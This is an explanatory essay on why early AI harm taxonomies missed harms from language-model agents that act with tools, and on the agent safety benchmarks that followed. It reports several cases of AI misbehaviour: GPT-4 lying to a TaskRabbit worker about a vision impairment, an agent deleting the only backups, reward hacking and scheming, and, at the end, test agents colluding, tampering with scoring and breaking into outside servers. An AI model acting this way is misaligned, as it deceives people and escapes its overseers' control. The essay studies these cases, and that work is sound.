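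The most telling example may be one that Weidinger and colleagues invented to illustrate how a product can reinforce stereotypes. A man asks a voice assistant called Jannine to reserve a table for dinner, and she replies that his wish is her command. The entry concerns the submissive female persona, but Jannine has also agreed to act on a user's behalf. The taxonomy has no entry for what happens if she books the wrong night or pays a large deposit that nobody mentioned.

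### Placing the storage bill

Version A of the storage case fits easily under material harm from poor information, with a trusting user taking the last step. Weidinger and colleagues note that omitting critical information can cause harm even when nothing stated is false, and the assistant did not warn that these might be the only copies.

They also explain why the administrator might not check the commands. They argue that a model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to depend on the more accurate model. If she runs 100 commands from an assistant that is wrong once in 100, she should expect one bad command, and by then she may have stopped reading them. With the worse assistant, she would expect 50 bad commands and would probably give up on it after a few. The numbers are illustrative, but a similar worry is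 now common about people who approve an agent's actions one by one.

Version B doesn't fit any category as well. Nobody receives advice, so nobody acts on a false belief from the system. The employee isn't malicious, and the deletion leaks nothing and is neither toxic nor discriminatory. The closest category is overreliance, because Weidinger and colleagues mention people who "give authority" to a model's predictions without effective control, and the firm has done that by handing over its credentials. In that entry, however, the harm occurs because people mistake a fluent system for something with human abilities. The firm could know it was using software and still lose its records.

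The choice of taxonomy entry would affect the remedy. Someone who filed version B under overreliance might make the assistant seem less human or remind users that they are talking to a machine. Neither change would have saved the backups, but a rule requiring the scaffold to ask a person before deleting anything probably would have.

### Points of origin

Weidinger and colleagues also traced the risks to six sources: the choice of training data, the model's robustness against revealing what it has memorised, its formal structure and training process, the computing power it uses, the purposes people put it to, and the kinds of application that others can build on it. They warned that a risk need not be fixed at its source, and a fix at a later stage is sometimes easier. For example, a developer can address leaks of private data by removing the data from the training text, using differential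 privacy (a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person), or restricting who may use the model.

Two of the six resemble the designer's mistakes that Kenton and colleagues had described. Weidinger and colleagues explain that a model can do well on its training objective and badly in society, because the objective rewards it for matching its training text and some of that text is prejudiced. They describe misspecification without using the term. They could therefore connect a flawed objective to harm, but they connected it only to harms of speech.

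The connection between a model and its tools is not one of the six places. The closest is the purposes people put a model to, since the employee in version B deliberately used the model to do a job. But the discussion under that heading is about harmful purposes, including cases such as surveillance, where a system does more harm the better it works. Cutting a storage bill is a harmless purpose, and the harm comes from how the system pursues it. The 2022 version left out the separate analysis of origins and gave causes and possible mitigations alongside the risks.

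### What the researchers excluded

Agency is absent largely because of limits the researchers set on the scope of their work. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues covered the operation of language models, leaving out training, risks that depend on specific applications, and models that combine language with vision or robotics. They also left out risks they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art". For some of those they referred readers to work on existential risk and AI safety, including the paper by Kenton and colleagues. They also excluded superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described as a hypothetical machine far more capable than people.

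Weidinger and colleagues set narrower limits in 2022. They covered only "raw" language models, except for general conversational agents. They concentrated on risks in the best models of the day and again referred readers elsewhere for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. These limits exclude version B whether or not one of the taxonomy's categories would fit it, because the danger comes from an application that combines a model with a scaffold and a password.

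Both versions of the taxonomy often use the word "agent", but only for systems that can do nothing except talk. It nearly always appears in "conversational agent", a system that holds a dialogue. The 2021 appendix adopts Kenton and colleagues' text-only definition of a language agent.

Weidinger and colleagues also warned that users who perceive intent, agency or identity in a system may hold it responsible for its output, and so overlook its developers. They cited earlier work on "agency washing", the practice of hiding human responsibility behind a machine. Agency appears in the taxonomy mainly as something that users wrongly attribute to software. This view fits the outlook of the FAccT community and may have made a category of harms by agents less attractive, although the researchers never gave it as a reason for leaving one out.

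### The Stanford report

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), another broad account of the technology, did discuss goals. It was written for a Stanford research centre and published in August 2021, four months before the DeepMind taxonomy. It defines a foundation model as one that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, with large language models as the main example.

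In a section on AI safety and alignment, their report grants that existing models may be far from posing catastrophic risks. But it also points out that people can use a model in "goal-directed ways" even if it was trained only to predict the next word. For example, if the input describes an engineer who is reducing a storage bill and lists the steps taken so far, a likely continuation is the next step such an engineer would take. A program that executes each continuation will then try to cut the bill, even though nobody trained the model to do that.

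The report placed this discussion among its technical topics, along with data, computer systems and interpretability. It put fairness, misuse, the environment, economics and ethics in a separate part on society, which resembles the DeepMind taxonomy. In discussing whether developers should release their models, Bommasani and colleagues say that the possible harms centre on misuse. They argue that large organisations could build their own models anyway, so the harms to weigh are those from people who couldn't. Their examples are spam, fake reviews and cheating on tests, all of which people do intentionally.

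The two groups knew each other's work. Iason Gabriel, who co-wrote the DeepMind taxonomy, gave feedback on the Stanford report, and Weidinger and colleagues cited that report for risks from models that combine language with other kinds of data. They had therefore read and recommended a document that included the idea that a text predictor could pursue a goal. The Stanford group also left this idea out of its own account of harm to society.

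### A review of published harms

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at Google, defines harms from the perspective of the people affected, as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from deploying and operating a system in the world. It aims to combine the scattered lists of such harms into one.

They searched a large database of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", "allocative harm" and "harm taxonomy", and found 85 articles. They added 125 sources by following citations and searching other organisations' publications, and removed 38 that were unsuitable or unavailable in full, leaving 172. Two researchers recorded every kind of harm they found, and the group sorted the results into five themes. Three were already standard in the field: representational harm (demeaning portrayals), allocative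 harm (unfair distribution of resources) and quality-of-service harm (systems that work worse for some groups). The other two were interpersonal harms and harms to society.

The taxonomy includes a "loss of agency", meaning that a person loses the ability to make her own choices when an algorithm is making or shaping them. The entry concerns people because, under the taxonomy's definition, only someone with lived experience can suffer a harm. An AI agent could certainly cause such a loss, but the entry doesn't describe one.

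Shelby and colleagues also wrote that taxonomies that start from a system's failures help people examine how a particular technology might go wrong, but are often poor at anticipating who or what is harmed. They added that taxonomies of a single model, among which they counted one for large language models, are less useful to people who build products that combine several models. They had social media and search engines in mind, but this criticism applies directly to the DeepMind exclusions, because an agent is also a product with several working parts.

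Shelby and colleagues stopped collecting papers when further ones yielded no new kinds of harm, a standard known as saturation. This standard cannot reveal harms that the literature under review does not discuss. Alignment researchers mostly wrote about accidents, side effects and misspecified rewards, and few of their papers would have come up in a search for "representational harm". The review covered what computing researchers had written about harm, and by 2022 they had written very little about harm from language models that take actions.

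### Division of labour or failure of foresight

The most charitable explanation for the gap is that DeepMind had divided the work. Kenton, Weidinger, Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving all co-wrote both the 2021 taxonomy and *Alignment of Language Agents*, so the group already knew about misaligned goals. The two projects overlapped in time, and the taxonomy cited the alignment paper.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) appeared in October 2022, four months after the FAccT conference. Kenton and Jonathan Uesato, who had both co-written the taxonomy, also co-wrote this paper. It studied systems that competently pursue the wrong goal even though the designer specified the task correctly. Such a system does well in training because the wrong goal and the right one happen to produce the same behaviour there. Suppose a firm trains a program to delete duplicate files, and every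 old file in its training examples is a duplicate. The program may learn to delete old files, and it will make no mistakes until it meets an old file that is the only copy. Shah and colleagues found examples of this in several kinds of deep learning system and described hypothetical ways in which it could lead to catastrophe in more capable ones.

The taxonomy referred readers to other works for risks it did not cover, but those works left a gap. Kenton and colleagues had limited themselves to systems that write, and the others dealt with Armstrong's Oracle AI and with superintelligence. None of them covered a language model, no more capable than those in use, that makes an ordinary mistake while it holds the password to a storage account. Citing Kenton and colleagues for risks several years ahead was also odd, since their paper discussed existing models such as GPT-3.

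The case for a failure of foresight rests on the "anticipated" category, which contained ten risks that nobody had yet seen. The 2022 abstract says that the researchers anticipated these risks from "assessments of other language technologies", such as voice assistants and customer service chatbots. This method is good at finding harms that a better chatbot would make worse, but bad at finding new kinds of use that had no equivalent in the older technologies. The negotiation software was an exception because it was a language technology trained to reach a goal, and it supplied the evidence for the one risk in which a system pursues an objective.

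The sources used by Weidinger and colleagues already showed signs of language models' use as agents. Copilot was writing code. The 2022 version also mentions WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searches the internet and cites what it finds, and lists this ability as a mitigation for misinformation. That was reasonable, since a search changes almost nothing in the world. But a model that sends requests to outside systems and uses the replies is already working in the same loop as an agent. Weidinger and colleagues discussed how search affected the accuracy of the model's answers, but not what else a model might request.

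The omission of autonomous agency from these taxonomies is largely excusable. In 2021 a person usually had to fix the code a model wrote, and an agent built on GPT-3 would have failed at most long tasks, so few firms would have trusted it with a password. Weidinger and colleagues also called their work a snapshot in time and said they had probably missed risks that would become visible only later.

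The weak point of DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy is that it excluded risks as too far off according to how much more capable models would have to become. The danger in version B depends at least as much on access, which a developer can grant to any available model in an afternoon. By 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were writing about goal-directed agents built on language models. The DeepMind researchers had observed that the short time from research to application made risks harder for outsiders to anticipate, and concluded that laboratories like theirs had a special responsibility to anticipate them.

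Division of labour is therefore a good explanation for why the taxonomies omit misaligned goals, which colleagues were studying under another heading, but a poor one for why they omit harmful actions by competent, ordinary software. The taxonomies could have covered that risk in a single paragraph among the anticipated risks, without any theory of goals.

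## How the taxonomies shaped safety tests, and the first tests for autonomous behaviour

The DeepMind researchers intended their taxonomy to guide other people's work. From 2022, several teams, some of them at DeepMind, turned its entries into safety tests and training rules. Both applied to what a model wrote, which suited the chatbots of the time. Developers then began connecting models to tools, and a separate group of researchers started to test what a model could do.

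### What counted as harmful text

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs for a model with a method for scoring its outputs. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, all at DeepMind, tried to make it easier to turn a list of possible harms into a good benchmark. Several of them had co-written the taxonomy, which they cited along with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as an overview of the risks. They proposed six things that a benchmark designer should settle.

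Harms differ in whether a single output does the damage. A slur is harmful by itself. "He was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male may reinforce a stereotype, and a tester can see that pattern only across many outputs. Harms also differ in who gets hurt, which can be the person the text is about, the reader, someone the text appears to come from, or society at large.

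Rauh and colleagues applied their scheme to 17 existing benchmarks, all in English. Only four tested for harm in single outputs, and none directly measured unfair distribution of jobs, loans or other resources. In all but three, the person harmed was someone the text described.

Rauh and colleagues said they designed the scheme for language output, and it doesn't cover the storage case. The firm that loses its customer records in version B is not the subject, reader or apparent author of the delete command. "Society" doesn't fit either, since they meant harm that spreads widely, as when someone uses a model for weapons research. They did count the software around a model as part of its context, which would include a scaffold. But they used context to judge whether text was acceptable. For example, the same text might be acceptable in a news summary but not in a customer service chat.

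### Sparrow's rules

Sparrow was a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions and could search Google. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained it to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Their starting model seldom produced harmful language unless a user provoked it, so they had few failures to learn from. They instead consulted published work on harm to write the rules, then looked for conversations that broke them.

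Much of that published work was the 2021 taxonomy. An appendix traces the rules on stereotypes, hateful language, pretending to be human and misinformation to particular sections of the taxonomy. Weidinger herself helped choose the rules. Glaese and colleagues didn't claim the set was complete, and they left out harms they could not turn into a rule for a conversation, such as damage to the environment.

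To enforce the rules, they showed each human tester one rule and asked the tester to steer Sparrow into breaking it. The tester then judged whether it had. Using 14,576 of these conversations, with some ordinary ones, they trained a second model to estimate whether a reply broke a given rule. Other people compared possible replies and picked the best. Reinforcement learning then adjusted Sparrow to score well on both counts:

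$$R = R_{\text{preference}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i} - \text{penalties}$$

The first term rises with how much people are likely to prefer the reply, and the second averages the scores on *n* rules. The penalties discourage long or badly formatted replies.

After training, testers got Sparrow to break a rule in only 8 percent of their attempts. But the method missed some problems even within the harms it covered. Despite the rule against stereotypes, training raised Sparrow's score on one test of gender bias from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means an even balance and 1 means that the model always follows the stereotype. The rule applied to one conversation at a time, and this kind of bias appears only across many conversations.

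One rule did mention action. It barred Sparrow from claiming to take any actions in the real world, because the agent "can only converse, not e.g. send emails". Glaese and colleagues filed it under misinformation. Sparrow could not send an email, so any claim to have sent one was false. During development, testers rated 1,435 conversations against this rule and judged that 27 percent broke it. In version B of the storage case, "I have deleted the backups" would be true, so saying it would not break a rule against false claims.

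The only thing Sparrow could do outside the conversation was send queries to Google. In one version, the software decided whether to search by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to a search query and to an ordinary reply as the next turn. The reward for search queries left out the rule term, so the rules applied only to what Sparrow told the user. This was a sensible simplification for searches, but it would be a poor design for a model that could issue delete commands.

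### Questions a model should refuse

The test that followed the taxonomy most literally came from outside DeepMind. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 939 questions that they thought a responsible model should not simply answer. They took their five top-level categories from the 2021 taxonomy: information hazards (248 questions), malicious uses (243), discrimination and toxicity (176), misinformation (155), and interaction between people and chatbots (117). They divided these categories into 12 types of harm and about 60 specific risks.

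They dropped the taxonomy's sixth area, on automation, access and the environment. They explained that they were concerned with text-only models, which they assumed could not interact automatically with APIs, the interfaces through which programs use one another's services. This reason is strange because the area covers energy use, job losses and inequality, all of which a model can affect without calling an API. Perhaps they read "automation" as meaning software that acts. By August 2023, their assumption about APIs no longer held for the best-known chatbot.

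Wang and colleagues put the questions to six models and had three people label all 5,634 replies as harmful or harmless. Meta's LLaMA-2 gave 3 harmful replies, ChatGPT 14, Claude 16, GPT-4 23, Vicuna 52 and ChatGLM2 85. Even ChatGLM2's replies were harmless about 91 percent of the time.

They also sorted the replies by type. A harmless reply might refuse, reject the question's premise, give several points of view, add a suitable warning, or explain that the model lacked the ability or knowledge to answer. Replies that simply did as asked generally counted as harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

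The replies in which models said they lacked access are the hardest to interpret. When a question asked for private information about a person or an organisation, the models tended either to refuse or to say that they could not access it. The test counted both as safe. But a model that merely lacks access may no longer be safe once a firm connects it to its customer database, while a model that refuses might still do so.

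The dataset also contains only requests that ought to raise suspicion. "Cut our storage bill" isn't one, so the firm in version B would have learned nothing about the risk to its backups from a perfect score.

### Models begin to act

In December 2021, the month DeepMind released its taxonomy, OpenAI had a model that used a browser. *WebGPT* (2021) described training a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by generating commands to search the web, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The researchers noted that if the model could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model ever happened to try it.

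This is the same problem as in the boat race, but the action takes place on a public website instead of in a lagoon. The OpenAI researchers prevented it by not letting the model use forms, and they thought GPT-3 was nowhere near able to exploit the access it had. Their warning shows that in 2021 people could already describe, in a few sentences and in terms of existing technology, how a language model's own actions could cause harm.

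Access widened in spring 2023. On 23 March OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. One of the first connected it to thousands of applications, including Gmail. Six months earlier, Sparrow's rule had given sending emails as an example of what a dialogue agent can't do. A week after the plugins announcement, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal set by the user. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but anyone with an account and some patience could now set up something like version B.

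### The GPT-4 system card

Both research traditions appear in the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 that month, which describes the model's risks and what OpenAI had done about them. The card, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), has one heading for harms of representation, allocation and quality of service, which are standard terms in fairness research. Another heading covers "risky emergent behaviors", including the tendency to make long-term plans and to acquire power and resources. The card's abstract lists these behaviours among the model's capabilities, along with its skill at giving illicit advice.

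OpenAI used "agentic" to describe systems that could, for example, reach goals nobody had spelled out and plan over long periods. It explained that the word did not mean human-like or sentient.

For this part of the assessment, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on learning from human choices. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without help. It gave GPT-4 a scaffold, which also let the model delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up a language model on a new server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

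ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own. The experiments were preliminary and used early versions of the model without special training for such tasks. OpenAI noted that the final version had improved in ways that might matter. The result therefore offered little reassurance beyond GPT-4 as it stood in March 2023.

In a famous episode from the tests, a TaskRabbit worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. This was deception under the definition Kenton and colleagues had proposed two years earlier, which does not require intention. The worker responded as if the customer could not see well, which was false, and this response helped the model with its task.

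The card covered both fairness and autonomy but did not connect them. Testers looking for stereotypes examined the model's text, while ARC examined a model that could use tools. Nobody combined the two by testing, for example, whether an agent that hires people treats applicants fairly.

### Extreme risks

Two months later, researchers from 12 institutions, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, proposed this kind of testing more generally. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguished "dangerous capability evaluations", which test what a model can do, for example in cyberattacks or manipulation, from "alignment evaluations", which test whether it tends to use its abilities to cause harm.

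The storage case shows why a developer needs both kinds of test. Suppose the model has no permission to delete the backups. A capability test would measure whether it could find and use an administrator's password if told to. In an alignment test, the developer would give it the ordinary request to cut the bill, leave the password within reach, and see what it did. A model might pass the alignment test only because it isn't capable of taking the password, and a more capable next version might then take it. A model that can take the password but reliably doesn't is safer in a different sense, which is harder to establish.

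This was close to the category missing from the 2021 and 2022 taxonomies, since the list of dangerous capabilities included long-term planning and the ability to spread to other computers. However, Shevlane and colleagues concentrated on catastrophes that cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A firm losing its customer records would fall far below that threshold. By mid-2023, there were tests for harmful sentences and proposals for testing catastrophic agents, but neither obviously covered everyday accidents involving ordinary agents.

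Do-Not-Answer, published three months later, cites the proposal for the idea of dangerous capabilities. It adopted only the part about misuse, such as people using a model for cyberattacks or terrorism, and measured whether models refused to help.

### Weidinger's revision of 2023

In October 2023, Laura Weidinger and a partly different DeepMind group argued in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) that testing a model by itself cannot establish that it is safe. They drew on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents can arise from the way parts work together, even when each part passes its own inspection.

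"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" proposed testing at three layers. For misinformation, testers check at the capability layer whether the system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer they check whether people believe those statements, and at the systemic impact layer they study what happens to public trust once the system is widely used. A developer can work on all three layers at once.

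The framework suits agents fairly well, although its examples are about content. A capability test of the storage assistant would run it in a copy of the account and count wrong deletions. An interaction test would check whether administrators still read the commands after fifty harmless ones. At the systemic layer, evaluators would study what happens if the same model makes the same mistake at thousands of firms.

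The paper also merged earlier taxonomies into six areas of harm: representation and toxicity; misinformation; information and safety; malicious use; human autonomy and integrity; and socioeconomic and environmental harms. It dropped the 2021 area of human-computer interaction and added "human autonomy and integrity".

The title refers to human autonomy. Weidinger and colleagues define the area as AI systems "compromising human agency, or circumventing meaningful human control", and their example is a system that becomes someone's trusted partner and uses the relationship to nudge the person into unsafe behaviour. This grew out of the 2021 entry on manipulation. The second half of the definition could also cover a system that disables its off-switch, which certainly circumvents human control, and arguably one that deletes files before anyone can object. But the paper's summary gives no example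 of that kind, and a test designer who worked from it would probably write questions about emotional dependence.

Weidinger and colleagues then collected every safety test they knew of, up to 10 October 2023, that had been applied to a generative system. They found 83 tests for representation harms, of which 17 percent dealt with gender and occupation and 60 covered only text. They found few tests for human autonomy and integrity. Three-quarters of all the tests scored text, four covered audio, and none covered video.

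The researchers sorted the tests by the kind of output scored: text, image, audio, video or a combination. They had no category for actions, so a test of an agent that deletes files would have had to go under text, because a command is text. The paper also defined an AI system as a model with its filters, ready for someone to build into a product, which left out the scaffold and credentials added later. The researchers found three large gaps, in the risks covered, the types of media, and the attention to people and society, but their categories made it hard to notice that tests of actions were missing too.

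### Do safe replies predict safe actions?

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, count only two agent safety benchmarks in 2023 and 40 by March 2026. One of the more realistic is OpenAgentSafety, which gives an agent real tools, including a command line, a web browser and a messaging service, inside an isolated environment. Each of its 356 tasks takes several exchanges. Even when the user's request was benign, agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86 percent of the tasks that offered an opportunity for harm.

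AgentHarm is closer in design to Do-Not-Answer, because in both the user openly asks for something harmful and the model should refuse. It has 110 basic tasks, involving harms such as fraud, and each requires an agent to use two to eight simulated tools in a sensible order. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about half of them, whereas GPT-4 had given harmful replies to 2.4 percent of the questions in Do-Not-Answer.

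These figures aren't conclusive, because the models and requests differ and the designers of agent tests look for situations that cause trouble. SafePro comes closer to a direct comparison. It has 275 professional tasks from 51 occupations, and most models acted unsafely in about half or more of them. The models could recognise what was unsafe, so that ability was evidently a poor guide to what they did during a task. Adding safety instructions reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 percent.

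Some gap is to be expected because a chatbot only has to decline a bad request once, whereas an agent makes a long series of choices, most of which look harmless. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one in a 50-step task would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Real steps aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but a failure rate that sounds excellent for single replies can be bad for long tasks.

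Li and colleagues also produced or collected results for twelve models on four agent benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks agree with one another. AgentHarm tests how agents respond to harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the emails or web pages it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks legal or ethical constraints under pressure to reach a target, a situation close to the storage case. The table gives the share of unsafe results for five of the models.

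| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

On this evidence, a model's rank depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues measured the agreement between the four rankings as 0.10 using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so these agreed slightly less than expected by chance, though the difference is well within the noise. Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks may measure independent aspects of safety.

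That conclusion needs some caution. Ten of the eleven models with results on all four tests scored zero on InjecAgent, so that test hardly ranks them. The samples are also small, with 50 tasks per model on two of the benchmarks.

The AgentDojo column is the most puzzling. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 250 cases there but none of the 50 on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to capable agents following all instructions, including the hidden ones, and note that the models rank similarly across most of AgentDojo's settings. But the rankings would be just as consistent if someone had accidentally reversed the benchmark's scoring. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. If it had, Grok 4.20 would be the worst of the eleven models on all four tests, and most of the disagreement would disappear. The result deserves an independent check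 before anyone relies on it.

Li and colleagues' count of what the 40 benchmarks measure is more reliable. They found that 34 run in simplified test environments and that 24 measure only safety, not whether the agent can do the job. An agent too clumsy to cause damage can therefore look safe, as a chatbot without access did on Do-Not-Answer. Only six of the 40 mainly test for problems that arise from the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown, and all six date from 2025 or 2026. In one of them, removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) from 59 percent to 3 percent. This suggests that what an agent has access to can strongly affect even behaviour that seems to come from its character.

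Li and colleagues sort agent risks into ten categories, including misuse, unsafe use of tools, misaligned goals, loss of control and privacy, but not discrimination. They exclude the established bias tests because those score text and involve no action, and they note that the agent benchmarks define harm in mostly Western, English-language terms. Most of these benchmarks would not detect an agent that rejects women when screening job applicants.

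## "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" and the dispute over calling software an agent

In June 2023 Chan and colleagues brought the subject of autonomous agency to FAccT, the conference where Bender and colleagues had criticised large language models and the DeepMind group had presented its shorter taxonomy. The 22 researchers worked mostly at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at the University of Cambridge, and their backgrounds included both sociotechnical harms and AI alignment. Shalaleh Rismani had co-written the 2022 review of sociotechnical harms, and Lauro Langosco had led a study of systems that learn the wrong goal from a correct objective.

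"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" cited that review and the DeepMind taxonomy as attempts to anticipate harm, and aimed to extend the effort to systems that act. It agreed with Bender and colleagues that people should not exaggerate what a model can do, but argued that understating it is also a mistake, because people don't prepare for harms from an ability they think a system lacks. It used the word "agency" to dispute the view that developers fully control how their systems behave.

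### Four characteristics

Chan and colleagues named four characteristics that they said increase a system's agency, particularly in combination. They did not draw a line between agents and other software. The table defines each characteristic and gives ratings for the two versions of the storage case. The ratings are rough judgements because the 2023 paper has no scale.

| Characteristic | How far the system... | Version A, chat assistant | Version B, agent with credentials |
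|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it | Medium: it chooses the measures but can't carry them out | High |
| Directness of impact | affects the world with no human stepping in between | Low, if the administrator reads the commands | High |
| Goal-directedness | behaves as if someone had built it to achieve one measurable objective | Low: it gives one relevant reply | Medium: each step serves a lower bill |
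| Long-term planning | makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead | Low | Low: two linked steps within minutes |

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" uses a literature review as an example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers, takes notes and writes the document. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would look through related work on the internet by itself, as OpenAI's WebGPT could to some extent, and the user would not need to choose the papers or be able to.

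Underspecification is easy to confuse with misspecification. An underspecified instruction leaves open how to do a task, which is why an agent is useful, while a misspecified instruction describes the wrong task. "Cut the bill" was both underspecified and misspecified.

Chan and colleagues associated autonomy mainly with directness of impact, which is why they could count a factory robot as autonomous but not agentic. A welding robot changes the car directly, but engineers have programmed its movements, so it rates close to zero on underspecification.

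The two storage arrangements differ most in directness of impact. Version B isn't very agentic by this standard, since listing and deleting some files hardly counts as long-term planning. The firm still loses its records, because a system with the right password can do serious damage with little agency.

Chan and colleagues saw their work as continuing fairness research on automated decision-making. They extended it to systems that receive a task but no detailed instructions, and to systems that make decisions over long periods in open-ended environments.

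### Why they expected more agency

Some agentic systems were already in use in 2023, mostly out of public view. Google used reinforcement learning to control data centre cooling, and Amazon used it in its supply chain. Chan and colleagues expected more such systems because they could bring profit, military advantage and scientific prestige, and because regulators had mostly ignored them. The draft EU AI Act, for instance, based its risk tiers on the type of data and the setting in which an organisation used a system.

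"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" also described "emergent agency", which developers don't deliberately build. Researchers had found that adding "let's think step by step" to a language model's input greatly improved its multi-step reasoning, which is useful in long tasks. Developers who only wanted a model to generate better text might therefore also make it better at planning.

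### Harms that build up slowly

Chan and colleagues began with harms that are systemic, meaning embedded throughout society, and delayed. Decisions that look trivial individually can be destructive together. They cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

The rent example illustrates systemic harm better than agency, because a simple pricing formula could have a similar effect if enough landlords used it. The second example, recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning, is more relevant since it involves long-term planning. YouTube, Meta and Spotify had all put such systems into their products.

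The danger comes from the period over which the system counts its reward. In an invented example, a user watches 10 minutes of cooking videos a day. She would watch only 6 minutes of angry political videos, but after a week of them she would watch 20 minutes a day. A system that maximises today's viewing time shows her cooking videos. A system that maximises viewing time over 30 days shows her political videos, because they yield 7 × 6 + 23 × 20 = 502 minutes, compared with 300 for cooking. It changes her tastes without being instructed to, because doing so increases her viewing time over the month.

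The research Chan and colleagues cited shows that these systems have such an incentive, but not how often commercial recommenders act on it. They called measuring the effect in real products an open problem, and they acknowledged evidence on both sides about whether social media cause polarisation or mental illness.

Fairness researchers had already studied delayed harms, including environmental damage and the long-term effects of decisions on different groups. They were unfamiliar with systems that could gain by causing the delayed effects.

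### Who loses power

Power was already a central theme of fairness research, and researchers had shown how automated decisions can disempower individuals, for example in the courts. Chan and colleagues extended this work to whole communities, which can lose the ability to govern themselves collectively.

In one scenario, power moves away from all humans. A government might hand taxation policy to a system outright, or many organisations might each delegate a little more every year, with none seeing enough risk in its own small step to stop. "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" also draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that people can meaningfully consent to authority only if they can learn the reasons for its decisions. A single decision is hard to explain, and a plan that unfolds over years is harder. On this view, a tax system run by an agent could set sensible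 rates and still lack legitimacy.

In the other scenario, power concentrates in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite": software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, who often move between these roles. Increasing a system's agency by scaling it up takes a lot of computing power, which favours large companies. Agents might also let those companies move into work that software can't yet do, such as running a business.

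Both scenarios could come true, though they seem to point in opposite directions. A few companies could gain power over everyone else by running agents whose decisions the companies themselves could not follow. The second scenario was more familiar at FAccT. DAIR's March 2023 statement had listed the concentration of power among the harms that AI companies were already causing.

### Reward hacking and instrumental goals

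Chan and colleagues took the remaining harms from alignment research. They retold the boat-racing story and added a finding that reward hacking can increase abruptly when developers enlarge a model or train it for longer. This happens because a more capable model is better at finding ways to score highly that its designers did not foresee. They worried about the consequences in finance, health care and law, where designers might know the risk and deploy the system anyway if the harm would fall on other people.

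That last point connects this work to fairness research, which had long studied companies that leave others to bear the harms of their products. The remedies also draw on that field, where researchers had developed standard documents that describe datasets and models. A 2022 proposal for "reward reports" applied the idea to what a system appears to be optimising. A reward report on version B might have recorded that the agent reduces the bill and that nothing in its objective protects the only copy of a file.

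Chan and colleagues relied on a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues for evidence that language models might develop instrumental goals. The study found that more training with reinforcement learning can make a language model more often express goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off, with no apparent instruction to do so. Chan and colleagues warned against overstating the result, since expressing a desire to pursue a goal is different from pursuing it, but they treated it as an additional reason for caution.

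By 2026 there was evidence of agents taking such steps. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes an outside review of an internal OpenAI test, in which agents worked on cybersecurity tasks that were sometimes practically impossible to complete as intended. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages and divided the labour. Some tried to interfere with the scoring. They also found a way onto the internet, and many reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while searching for information that would help them. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, says roughly 700 of them broke into the company's servers.

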